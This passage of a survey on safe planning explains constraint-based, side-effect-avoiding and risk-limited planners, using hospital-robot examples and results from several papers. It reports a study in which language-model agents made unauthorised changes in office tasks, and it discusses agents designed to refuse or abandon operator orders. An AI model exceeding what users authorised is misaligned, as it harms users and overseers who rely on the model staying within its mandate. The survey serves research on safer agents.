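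"Always" constraints can also contradict each other. If a fire officer writes "always (the ward door is closed)" and a ward manager writes "always (the ward door is open)", no plan satisfies both. Weld and Etzioni point out that checking general behavioural constraints for such conflicts is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every set. But any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent. An agent ordered to disturb neither open doors nor closed ones can obey both orders by leaving every door as it found it.

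An agent can always satisfy every dont-disturb constraint at once by doing nothing, because it then changes nothing. But the constraints may still rule out the goal, as when the medicine is behind a closed door that the robot may not touch. They also leave out harm through inaction, so a robot that stands still instead of delivering insulin counts as perfectly safe.

### Trade-offs and resources

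A strict ranking applies no matter how small the harm or how large the benefit of allowing it. An agent under the tape constraint may not delete one forgotten draft, even if a heart monitor needs the space for its recordings. Weld and Etzioni asked whether an agent could handle trade-offs without the heavy computation that decision theory requires.

In PDDL3, Gerevini and Long let the modeller mark some constraints as preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Constraints that nobody is willing to trade away remain hard, so every valid plan must satisfy them. In one of their examples, the penalties for violating three preferences are 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11, and a plan that violates the second and third scores 6. The second plan ranks higher because its total penalty is lower.

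Penalties can misrepresent harm in ways that are easy to miss. PDDL3 records only whether a plan violates a preference, not by how much. The penalty also depends on how the modeller groups the cases. Gerevini and Long give the example of tourists who would like to visit Paris. If the modeller writes a single preference that all of them visit Paris, the plan incurs one penalty whether one tourist misses out or all of them do, whereas with one preference per tourist it incurs a penalty for each who misses out. If a hospital wrote "no patient is woken" as a single preference, a robot that had woken one patient would incur no further penalty for waking the other thirty.

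Some goals legitimately require using things up. Weld and Etzioni's example is making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs, so what matters is how many are broken. They suggested a third constraint, min-consume, that would make the agent use as little of a valuable resource as possible. But finding the plan that uses the least may require exhaustive search, which they had chosen constraints to avoid. PDDL3 makes it easy to state that a plan should use little fuel, but finding the best plan is still hard.

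These methods also give no protection against a change that nobody thought to forbid, because a planner can follow only the constraints someone has written.

### Other people and unknown facts

To stop people from harming themselves, Weld and Etzioni considered adding the name of a person or agent to each constraint. If the name is "self", the constraint restricts only the planning agent's own actions. If it is "Sam", the agent also cleans up after Sam and tries to stop him from deleting files that have no copy, and if it is "everyone", the agent does this for all users. Guarding against other people's actions doesn't fit classical planning, which assumes a static world where only the planning agent acts.

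The assumption of a static world also weakens the protection of files. If an agent copies paper.tex to tape and another user wipes the tape before the agent deletes the original, the file is lost even though each of the agent's actions passed the test.

Because the planner treats unlisted facts as false, the way a modeller phrases a fact can determine whether missing knowledge does harm. If nobody recorded whether paper.tex is on tape, the planner assumes that it isn't and makes a copy, which wastes a little time. But if nobody recorded whether a patient is standing behind a door, the planner assumes that there is no patient and opens the door. The modeller could replace "there is a patient behind the door" with "the space behind the door is clear", so that the robot would have to look before opening any door.

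In a Markov decision process, where one action can lead to several states, a designer can still forbid or require particular actions or states. The program that computes the policy must apply these rules before it compares costs. Suppose a robot that drives down a wet ramp has a 98% chance of reaching the bottom and a 2% chance of sliding into a stairwell, which the designer has forbidden. The program removes "drive down the ramp" from the robot's options because the action can end in a forbidden state. If this leaves the robot with no permitted action at the top of the ramp, the program must also forbid that position and every action that might lead there. It repeats this process until there is nothing more to remove.

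If a planner rejects every plan that could cause harm, the remaining plans are certain to be safe, as long as every outcome with probability zero in the model is also impossible in the building where the robot operates. In a busy corridor, however, almost every movement has some tiny chance of ending in a collision. A strict prohibition would leave the robot with no options except perhaps standing still, so designers often limit the probability of harm instead.

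### Plans that change through learning

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011), which first appeared in 2000, applied the call to arms to agents that modify their own plans. Asimov's law is too general to test on a machine, so Gordon replaced it with specific rules such as "Never delete a user's file". An agent that obeys such a rule when it leaves the laboratory might break it after adapting to new conditions.

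In Gordon's example, a lander and two rovers explore a planet. One rover collects samples far away and hands them to the other, which carries them to the lander. Each machine's plan is a diagram of states joined by arrows, and each arrow has a condition that determines when the machine follows it. The team has two rules. The second rover must never deliver while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and whenever the first rover delivers something, the lander must eventually receive a delivery. Before the mission, a model checker searches every state the combined plan can reach and confirms that the plan obeys both rules.

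Then the lander's transmitter breaks, and the lander adapts by deleting "transmit" from its plan. Gordon proved that some changes like this can never break a rule, so the agents don't need to check the plan again:

| Change to the plan | "Never" rules | "Eventually" rules |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an arrow or narrow its condition | Still hold | Still hold |
| Move a condition to an existing arrow from the same state, or stay put instead of moving on | Still hold | May fail |
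| Add an arrow or widen its condition | May fail | May fail |

Removing an arrow, as in the first row, can only reduce the set of things the machines might do, so if all of the original behaviours obeyed the rule, the remaining ones do too. This is surprising when the arrow lies between a delivery and its receipt, since cutting that path looks like a way to lose samples. However, there may be no behaviours left, and Gordon notes that the agent must separately check that its plan is not useless. Staying put is riskier for "eventually" rules, because a rover's samples may never arrive if it waits forever, even though it does nothing forbidden.

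When a change might break a rule, Gordon's algorithms recheck only what the change could have affected. In experiments, one of them was up to half a billion times faster than standard verification. Speed matters because the agents run these checks in the field, possibly in an emergency.

Gordon's guarantees depend on a very restricted form of learning. Each agent has an explicit plan that a program can search, and changes it one small edit at a time while its surroundings change gradually. Gordon also left open how an agent should repair a plan that fails the check.

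### Agents that refuse orders

People can give unsafe orders through inattention as well as malice. In experiments, users controlling several drones at once often failed to steer them around airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted. *R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites this as a reason to build agents that can disobey. It compares such agents to guide dogs, which learn to refuse a command to walk into traffic.

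Their agents use hierarchical task network planning, in which a planner breaks a task such as "reach the orange location" into smaller tasks until only single actions remain. The designer adds directives, which are yes-or-no tests on a state, such as "is the drone in a hazard zone?" Before each action, the agent tests its current state and the state it expects next. If either state violates a directive, a repair procedure that the designer wrote for that domain changes the remaining tasks.

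If an agent starts in a hazard zone, an "always" constraint would leave it without a valid plan, and a dont-disturb constraint would not require it to leave. With directives, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues' agent can treat the violation as something to correct and then carry on with its task.

They compared three agents. The "compliant" agent ignores the directives, the "nonadaptive" agent stops when its order would break one, and the "adaptive" agent looks for a way round. In the first experiment, five simulated drones flew to separate destinations on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with ten hazard zones. The zones moved at random, with a probability that the researchers varied from 0% to 50% at each time step. Each figure is an average over 100 runs, and the ranges cover the different probabilities:

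| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 2 to 3 | 4 to 6 |
| Nonadaptive | 2 to 2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4 to 4.5 | 0 |

The adaptive drones missed some destinations because a hazard zone covered them or a detour used up the drones' energy. In the second experiment, a game character collected gold among monsters that it could fight or avoid. The compliant version of the character died in more than half of the games. The adaptive version never died and collected the most gold, though it abandoned its order if a monster was standing on the gold.

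The zeros in the table follow from the rules of the simulation. Hazard zones never appear on top of a drone, every move has exactly one outcome, and zones always have gaps between them, so a drone that looks one step ahead cannot get caught. The experiment does measure what is lost by obeying the directives, but the rules favour the adaptive drones here too. Each drone starts with 38 energy points. A normal step uses one point and a step into or out of a hazard zone uses 20, so a compliant drone that flies into a zone and out again needs 40, more than it starts with. If crossing a zone used less energy, the compliant drones would reach more destinations and the loss from staying safe would be easier to see.

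Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. A drone that cannot turn back would have to look further ahead. If an order breaks two directives at once, the agent picks one arbitrarily and repairs the plan for that one, which would be a poor way to choose between protecting a car's passenger and protecting the pedestrians in front of it. The researchers also mention a drone that can avoid a crash only by flying through a hazard zone, but they leave such conflicts to future work.

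They want future versions to explain each refusal, justify it by defensible principles, and let the user override it. Allowing overrides would reverse Weld and Etzioni's ranking, in which no order outranks a dont-disturb constraint. The drone would still stop at the edge of the restricted airspace until somebody confirmed the order, which would help a distracted operator but would not stop one who wanted to fly it over the airport.

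## Side effects of goals that leave things out

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while pursuing its goal. Several groups then looked for ways to keep planners from making harmful changes that aren't covered by the goal or by constraints such as dont-disturb.

### Three questions about a change

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a side effect as any change in the real world that carrying out a plan causes and that the goal did not explicitly ask for. This covers harmless changes as well as changes the planner cannot predict. Two things therefore remain to find out: whether the domain model has a fluent for the change, and whether the change is bad for anyone. On a medicine delivery, the answers might look like this:

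| Change | Did the goal ask for it? | Does the model have a fluent for it? | Is it bad for anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medicine is at the ward | Yes | Yes | No |
| The robot is at the ward | No | Yes | No |
| The fire door is open | No | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's wheels have left water on the floor | No | No | Yes |

The medicine's absence from the pharmacy is also a side effect, but no plan can avoid it. Klassen and McIlraith (2021), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, call a side effect "necessary" if it occurs in every plan that reaches the goal, and "discretionary" otherwise. The open fire door is a discretionary side effect as long as the robot can close it again.

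*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) defines negative side effects differently, as undesired effects that the agent's model leaves out. This definition includes the water but not the open door. The two need different treatment because the planner can predict the open door from its own model but needs outside information to learn about the water.

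### Learned domain models

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that side effects will become a bigger problem as programs learn domain models from data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who write a domain model by hand usually develop the goal along with it, so the goal covers the parts of the model they want changed.
2. When a program learns the model, the person who sets the goal may not know which fluents it contains or exactly what they mean.
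3. That person has also had less reason to think the situation through, and may expect the planner to fill any gaps with common sense.
4. People will therefore leave more out of their goals, and a planner is free to change whatever the goal leaves out.

For example, someone who writes a "drive" action by hand has to consider what happens to objects in the robot's path, and may think of the vase, but someone who uses a learned model can skip that step. They may also misread a fluent such as "small" if they don't know how small an object has to be to count. If learned models bring planning into wider use, Klassen and colleagues expect untrained people to set more of the goals, especially if software turns ordinary sentences into goals.

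The first premise is the weakest. A handwritten model can also make a goal look complete by leaving out the fluents that would reveal the damage. The delivery model has no fluent for water, so its goal seems to be missing nothing, but the floor still gets wet. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that handwritten models carried this risk too. They don't measure how much people leave out with either kind of model, so the argument is a reason to expect more side effects but not an estimate of how many more.

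They also point out that a learned model meant for many tasks may have a very large vocabulary, including fluents such as "the vase is broken" that the user never mentioned. A planner could then predict that an action would break the vase and avoid it without being told to. This works only if the learning program keeps those fluents. If it builds its vocabulary from camera images, it may keep only the distinctions that people's usual goals require.

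*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives some evidence of how often planners overstep everyday requests, though its planners were language models with no learned domain model of this kind. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The researchers listed in advance which changes each request authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change outside the list, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked it to reply to a customer.

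Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure is inflated because 45 of the tasks were ambiguous requests for which the right response was to ask a question. Those tasks had no goal conditions, so the scoring program automatically counted their goals as met. On the other 156 tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The test measures only whether the user had authorised a change, not whether the change hurt anyone.

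### Three ways to limit change

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) presents three methods for classical planning. Each method chooses the plan with the lowest side-effect score among those that reach the goal.

A *fluent-preserving* plan changes as few fluents as possible. The score compares the initial and final states, counting each fluent that became false and each fluent outside the goal that became true. Computing the score needs no information beyond the domain model, but it gives an open fire door the same weight as the robot's new position.

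A *goal-preserving* plan keeps other agents' goals within reach. The designer supplies a list *H* of pairs, each made up of an agent *i* and a goal *G* that this agent might pursue and could reach at the start. Each pair has a weight *w*. The score of a plan π is

Σ *w*(*G*, *i*), summed over the pairs in *H* for which *i* can no longer reach *G* after π

The weight can stand for the probability that the agent will want that goal next, or for how important it is to keep the option open.

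A *policy-preserving* plan leaves other agents able to reach their goals in the ways they already do. Here the list contains agents' goals and the policies they already use to reach them. If a robot blocks a nurse's usual corridor, the nurse may still be able to reach the ward, but she has to notice the obstruction and work out another route. The policy-preserving method takes this extra effort into account, unlike the goal-preserving method.

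Earlier methods for Markov decision processes mostly protected the agent's own options. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward an agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. Klassen and colleagues object that a tall robot could keep all its own options while putting something on a shelf too high for anyone shorter to reach. Krakovna and colleagues had also found that the agent may gain by stopping people from doing anything irreversible. They remove this incentive by ignoring future tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had followed a default course, such as doing nothing.

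### The truck and the animals

Klassen and colleagues illustrate their methods with a robot truck that drives to a factory across a grid. It leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells on its way. With all weights equal to 1, three possible plans compare as follows:

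| Truck's plan | Beaver to tree | Beaver to wood | Raccoon to fountain | Goals blocked | Policies broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | 3 | 3 |
| Clean three cells for the beaver | Usual path | Usual path | Blocked | 1 | 1 |
| Clean cells for both animals | Usual path | Blocked | New path | 1 | 2 |

Under the goal-preserving method, cleaning only for the beaver scores the same as cleaning for both animals, because either plan blocks one goal. The policy-preserving method cleans only for the beaver, because the raccoon's new path is not the one it was going to take. If the designer gave the raccoon's goal a weight of 2, the goal-preserving truck would have to clean for both animals. It would have to clean four cells to keep all three goals reachable.

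The fluent-preserving truck changed 13 fluents, compared with 17 under an ordinary plan, but still blocked all three goals. Removing a patch of oil lowers the number of changed fluents by the same amount wherever the patch is, so preserving fluents doesn't favor cleaning the cells that the animals need.

### Results and running times

To compute these plans, Klassen and colleagues rewrite each problem so that an existing cost-minimising planner can solve it. After reaching the goal, the planner must check off every fluent. Each changed fluent adds 1 to the plan's cost and unchanged fluents add nothing, so the lowest-cost plan is the one with the fewest changes. For goal-preserving plans, the planner saves the state it has reached, simulates every other agent's attempt from that state, and adds the weight of every goal left unachieved to the cost.

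They tried the methods on twelve problems, one with the truck and the rest from three domains adapted from planning competitions. Their *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* describes these domains. In "floortile", for instance, robots paint a floor and can't stand on painted tiles, and in "storage" hoists move crates. Four of the problems show how much the results vary:

| Problem | Goals blocked: ordinary plan | Fluent-preserving | Goal-preserving | Policies broken: ordinary plan | Fluent-preserving | Policy-preserving |
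|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floortile-a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Floortile-c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Storage-c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In floortile-a, the fluent-preserving plan changed two fluents instead of six, but blocked a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan. Making fewer changes can therefore leave other agents worse off. Klassen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the sizes of the improvements, because they depend heavily on the domain.

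Ordinary planning took at most half a second on each problem, and every method for avoiding side effects took more than ten times as long. The goal-preserving plan for the truck took about 39 seconds. The researchers also made versions of storage-c with two or three copies of each object. The extra copies were irrelevant to the task, but the time to find a fluent-preserving plan rose from about 8 seconds to 54 with two copies and 213 with three.

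This slowdown could make it harder for planners to use learned models with large vocabularies to notice side effects, because such models would contain many objects unrelated to the task. Klassen and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to their program, which writes out every possible action separately, and expect better versions to scale further.

Their methods also assume that the other agents wait until the truck has finished, and they account for only the next goal. Several robots working at once can cause harm that none would cause alone. For example, two delivery robots might each leave enough room for a bed to pass but block the corridor when they stop side by side. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) presents a way to divide the penalty for such joint harm by estimating each robot's contribution, based on what would have happened if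 that robot had acted differently.

### Asking the user

A robot can ask other people what they need instead of guessing. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) divide the features of the world into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must leave alone, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the uncertain features alone too until it learns otherwise. It then looks for questions whose answers might let it use a better policy.

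In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch quickly. The fastest route dirties a carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and some of these also require moving a box. The robot doesn't know whether the user minds any of this. It never needs to ask about a box or door that isn't on any route it might choose, and it needs to ask about the boxes in its way only if it may open the door.

If the robot can ask about only *k* features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Let *u*(*Q*, *C*) be the value of the best policy it may use after asking about the features in *Q*, when *C* is the set that the user really would allow it to change. The regret of asking *Q* is

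max over *Q′* and *C* of [*u*(*Q′*, *C*) − *u*(*Q*, *C*)]

where *Q′* is any other question about *k* features. If the robot asks only about a box, for instance, the worst case may be that the user would have allowed it to cross the carpet. The robot then takes a long detour for want of a better question.

Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm in 1,500 simulated offices with ten carpets each. It always found a question with the smallest possible regret, and was faster than an exhaustive search. The experiments involved no people, so they don't show how many questions a busy nurse would answer, or how reliably. When the robot has no policy it knows to be safe, the goal in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) is to ask the fewest questions needed to find one or prove that none exists.

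### Accepting a small loss on the task

Saisubramanian and colleagues object that a robot that stops whenever it cannot avoid side effects is of little use to a user who would accept some damage to get the job done. They make the task the first objective and reducing side effects the second. A number called the slack, δ, sets how much task performance the robot may give up to reduce side effects.

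Their example is a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug on the way. Suppose the direct route takes 20 seconds and the route around the rug takes 23. The robot then needs a slack of at least 3 seconds to avoid the rug completely. If the detour took ten times as long, the user might prefer to let the robot dirty the rug. The algorithm finds the smallest sufficient slack by solving the problem with and without the actions that cause side effects and taking the difference in cost. In the simulations, this slack was typically no more than 15% of the cost of the task.

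The robot is not told in advance that dirty rugs are a problem, so it has to learn a penalty for dirtying them from feedback. People can approve or reject individual actions, correct the robot as it works, or demonstrate the task. Learning from corrections took relatively few examples, but someone had to watch the robot constantly. Demonstrations were less reliable, partly because they gave the robot no information about situations the demonstrator never entered.

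Zhang and colleagues' robot treats an unknown change as forbidden, while Saisubramanian and colleagues' robot treats it as acceptable until feedback suggests otherwise. The second default is reasonable because Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical. A hospital could sensibly use it for scuffed floors, but should probably have the robot ask before moving anyone's medicine.

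### Hard cases

Users sometimes want an irreversible change. Suppose a robot is told to shred an expired patient record. Klassen and colleagues' three methods would not make it refuse, because they only compare plans that reach the goal. But if the list of goals to protect includes "a clerk reads the record", a goal-preserving robot with access to a photocopier would copy the record before shredding it. Zhang and colleagues' robot would not use the photocopier unless it knew it was allowed to make copies. The slack method penalizes whatever people dislike, whether or not it is permanent, so a robot using it could shred the wrong record before anyone had taught it not to.

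*Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines tasks in which reading a piece of information can irreversibly prevent a language model agent from making a change it still needs to make. The office test described above would not detect this, because it ignores everything an agent reads. A planner could avoid the problem if its domain model included a fluent for whether the agent has read the information.

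Methods that penalise all change discourage beneficial side effects. If a porter has propped a fire door open and the robot could easily close it, a fluent-preserving plan leaves it open because closing it would add to the count of changes. Zhang and colleagues' robot also leaves it open, and asks about it only if changing the door's position would help with the delivery. The goal-preserving method permits the robot to close the door but gives it no credit for doing so.

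A newer penalty counts only changes for the worse. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares each action *a* in state *s* with doing nothing, written ∅, using *N* imagined estimates *Q*ᵢ of how good the result would be:

penalty = (1/*N*) Σ |min(0, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅))|

An improvement adds nothing to the penalty, so this term would neither discourage the robot from closing the door nor encourage it to do so. Gains do not cancel losses, so an action that helps according to nine of the estimates but does harm according to the tenth still incurs a penalty for the tenth.

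Nearly all of these methods fail to prevent harm that the model has no fluent to represent. The robot cannot count a change it does not represent or ask about it. Missing fluents also make feedback less useful. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's model, people's reactions seemed contradictory because the same push was fine on bare floor and bad on a rug. The robot could no longer learn to avoid the rug reliably.

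People may discover such gaps only once a system is in use. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a self-driving car that stopped for birds because it lacked the knowledge that it could edge forward, startle them and drive on. Its developers later added that knowledge.

Until somebody adds the missing information to the domain model, a user can draw on knowledge that the robot lacks. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise suggest that a planner could offer several different plans, and a user who knows about the wet wheels could then pick the route that avoids the polished floor. Staff on a busy ward may not have time to compare plans. Saisubramanian and colleagues also propose changing the surroundings. Somebody watches the robot work, estimates the harm and makes a small change, such as moving the rug, as long as the robot can still do its job.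 In the hospital, a mat where the robot comes in would keep the floor dry without any change to the model.

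## Safety as a limit on the probability of failure

A domain model can have a fluent for everything that matters and still leave some risk. If strictly prohibiting collisions would keep the robot from moving at all, the designer could instead set a penalty for each collision, such as the equivalent of 200 minutes of delay, but the right penalty is hard to choose. It may be easier to set a limit on how often collisions may happen. Constrained planning means finding the best plan or policy among those that keep a stated cost or risk under such a limit.

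### Two costs and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process is a Markov decision process with a second cost. The planner looks for the policy that minimizes the expected first cost, such as the time taken, while keeping the expected second cost, such as the number of collisions, at or below a limit *u*.

Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, give the standard way to write this as a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently because every formula in it is a weighted sum. The unknowns are the numbers *x*(*s*, *a*). Each is the expected number of times in one run that the robot is in state *s* and takes action *a*. The program is:

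minimise Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *C*(*s*, *a*), subject to

1. Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *D*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *u*
2. out(*s*) − in(*s*) = 1 if *s* is the start, and 0 if *s* is any other state except a goal
3. Σ in(*g*) = 1, summed over the goal states *g*
4. *x*(*s*, *a*) ≥ 0

Here *C*(*s*, *a*) is the time that action *a* takes in state *s*, and *D*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of collisions it causes. The expected number of times the robot leaves *s* is out(*s*), the sum of *x*(*s*, *a*) over all actions. The expected number of times it arrives there is in(*s*), the sum of *x*(*s′*, *a′*) · *P*(*s* | *s′*, *a′*) over all states *s′* and actions *a′*.

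The first condition is the safety limit. The second makes the robot leave each state as often as it enters it, except for the start, which it leaves one extra time because it begins there. The third makes every run end at a goal. Under the best values, the robot in state *s* takes action *a* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) / out(*s*).

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route that takes 10 minutes with a collision risk of 0.02, and a slow route that takes 20 minutes with a risk of 0.001. A trip has at most one collision, and the hospital's limit is 0.005. The robot's only choice is at the pharmacy door, so the program shrinks to:

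minimise 10 · *x*(fast) + 20 · *x*(slow), subject to *x*(fast) + *x*(slow) = 1 and 0.02 · *x*(fast) + 0.001 · *x*(slow) ≤ 0.005

The fast route saves time, so the best policy uses it as often as the limit allows. Substituting 1 − *x*(fast) for *x*(slow) turns the limit into 0.019 · *x*(fast) ≤ 0.004, so the largest allowed value of *x*(fast) is about 0.21.

| Policy | Average minutes | Collision risk | Within the limit? |
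|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | 0.02 | No |
| Always slow | 20 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Fast on a random 21% of trips | 17.9 | 0.005 | Yes |

An ordinary Markov decision process with a goal to reach has an optimal policy that never randomises. If there is also a limit on a second cost, the best policy may need to randomise, because this lets the robot sometimes follow a non-random policy that would exceed the limit if the robot always followed it.

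### Is the randomising robot safe?

About one trip in five now carries four times the permitted risk. Over a thousand deliveries, the hospital can expect five collisions, roughly four of them on the 211 fast trips.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit was for. If the hospital wanted to hold down its total number of injuries, the policy does that. If it promised that no delivery would carry a risk above 0.005, about one trip in five breaks that promise. The linear program does not distinguish between these aims because it averages over the random choice. But the robot makes that choice before it sets off, and anyone who knows the result can then calculate whether that trip exceeds the limit. People who hear that a hospital limits the risk of its deliveries to 0.005 probably assume that the limit applies to each delivery.

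The designer can forbid randomising. In the example, the robot must then always take the slow route, which adds 2.1 minutes to the average trip and uses only a fifth of the permitted risk. In another paper, Schmalz and Trevizan note that fixed policies are often needed for practical reasons, for instance in aviation.

Fixed policies are also much harder to compute, since the planner can no longer use fractions to meet the limit exactly. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, notes that the problem becomes NP-hard even when the robot plans only two steps ahead, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Khonji's algorithm finds nearly optimal fixed policies in reasonable time, but only when few states at any one time lead to the same later states.

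### The number of collisions and the chance of one

An expected 0.01 collisions per trip can be a 1% chance of one collision or a 0.1% chance of ten. A constrained Markov decision process treats the two as equal. A chance constraint is a limit on the probability that a safety condition is ever violated, so it counts the second trip as ten times safer. Alyassi and Khonji (2023), in *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path*, define both kinds of limit for a run of *h* steps. In the notation used above, they are:

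- Limit on expected cost: E[Σ *D*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*)] ≤ *u*
- Chance constraint: Pr(failure at step 0, or 1, or … or *h*) ≤ Δ

E stands for the average over all possible runs, Pr for probability, and Δ for the permitted probability of failure.

Neither limit is better for every purpose. Under a chance constraint, hitting ten patients in one run is no worse than hitting one. The constraint also places no restriction on the robot after the first collision, because the run already counts as a failure. A hospital that cares about how many people get hurt should limit the expected number, perhaps in addition to the probability of failure.

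By Markov's inequality, the probability of at least one collision is at most the expected number of collisions, so a planner can easily enforce a 1% chance constraint by keeping the expected number at or below 0.01. Khonji warns that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. For example, a route with a 0.5% chance of ten light collisions satisfies the 1% constraint, but the planner would reject it because the expected number of collisions is 0.05.

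Constrained Markov decision processes limit expected costs, but they can also limit the probability of a collision. If the modeller adds a fluent for "the robot has already hit someone" and counts only the first collision, the expected count equals the probability of a collision. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) therefore go slightly too far when they argue in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that these processes cannot guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation because they limit only expected costs.

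Alyassi and Khonji use a similar idea. They define the execution risk of a state as the probability that the robot will fail there or at any later step. If *r*(*s*) is the probability of failing in state *s* itself, and the policy takes action *a* there, then

risk(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + (1 − *r*(*s*)) · Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · risk(*s′*)

The factor 1 − *r*(*s*) removes the runs that have already failed, so the formula doesn't count them twice. If a robot must pass two junctions with a 1% chance of failure at each, its total risk from the second junction onward is 0.01, and its total risk from the first onward is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199.

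Alyassi and Khonji's main application is a self-driving car on a highway where the human drivers' intentions are unknown. The planner picks the manoeuvres with the best expected performance that keep the probability of a collision below the limit. They also cover failures that build up over a run, such as a robot using more energy than its battery holds. For these, the planner adds the running total to the state. That creates a huge number of states, so they round the totals, and the robot may slightly exceed its budget as a result. A designer who can't accept this can set the budget a little lower.

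### Dividing the risk among the steps

Robots, aircraft and spacecraft move through continuous space rather than between discrete states, and calculating the exact probability that such a vehicle stays clear of every obstacle at every step is intractable. Ono, Williams and Blackmore's planner, p-Sulu, avoids this calculation with a method called risk allocation.

The probability that at least one of several failures happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. If the planner gives step *i* a risk of at most δᵢ and makes sure that

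δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ ≤ Δ

then the risk of the whole plan is at most Δ. This holds whether or not the failures are independent.

Dividing a 1% limit equally over ten steps allows each step a 0.1% probability of failure. If eight of the steps are in open space and two are in narrow spaces, the robot loses little by keeping well clear of obstacles in the open. The planner can then allow those eight steps only 0.01% each, or 0.08% in total, which leaves 0.46% for each narrow step.

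Each step's risk δ determines how far the robot must stay from an obstacle. If the errors in the robot's position follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the margin is σ · *z*(δ), where *z*(δ) is the number of standard deviations that the error exceeds with probability δ. With σ = 10 cm, the equal division requires a margin of 31 cm everywhere, while the better division requires 37 cm in the open and 26 cm at the narrow steps. A robot with only 28 cm of clearance to pass a parked trolley at a narrow step would have to turn back under the equal division but not under the better one.

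Ono and colleagues compare this to a racing driver who goes close to the wall at a corner, where it shortens the path, but stays away from it on the straight, where going closer gains nothing.

Adding up the risks overstates the total, because it counts a run with two failures twice. The error is small when failures rarely coincide. If the ten steps above fail independently, the real probability of failure is 0.997%, not 1%. The error is largest when the steps all fail together. A plan that divides 1% equally over ten steps then has a real risk of only 0.1%. The plan is still safe, but it takes longer than it needs to.

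### What p-Sulu did in simulation

A user of p-Sulu states goals, times and permitted risks together. For example, a passenger might ask to reach an airport via a scenic area in half an hour, with a failure risk of at most 0.001%. The planner then works out a schedule and a path.

Ono and colleagues first tested the part of the program that plans around obstacles. In 100 runs, a vehicle crossed a square with one obstacle in a random place, and its risk of failure had to stay below 1%. They compared their method with an equal division of risk and with a method that draws 100 random outcomes and plans a path that avoids the obstacle in nearly all of them:

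| Method | Average risk of failure | Average cost | Seconds to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division of risk | 0.96% | 0.666 | 54.8 |
| Equal division of risk | 0.02% | 0.726 | 0.4 |
| 100 random outcomes | 12.4% | 0.635 | 41.7 |

The equal division kept the vehicle far safer than necessary and raised the path cost by 9%. Random sampling gave the lowest path costs but exceeded the limit on the probability of failure by a factor of twelve. A hundred samples are too few to measure a 1% risk, and with 300 samples, solving a single problem took more than an hour.

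They also ran a planner that replaced the limit with a penalty for each step inside the obstacle, the same approach as counting a collision as *c* minutes of delay. With a penalty of 1, the vehicle always drove straight through the obstacle. With a penalty of 10, the probability of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100% depending on where the obstacle was, and with a penalty of 100 it ranged from 0.9% to 12%. A designer could raise the penalty further, but a value that works in one building might not work in another.

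The limit can change the whole route. In a simulated room, the vehicle could go through a narrow gap or take a detour. It took the gap when the permitted risk was 10%, at a cost of 1.21, and the detour when the permitted risk was 1%, at a cost of 3.64. Tightening the limit to 0.1% raised the cost only to 3.84.

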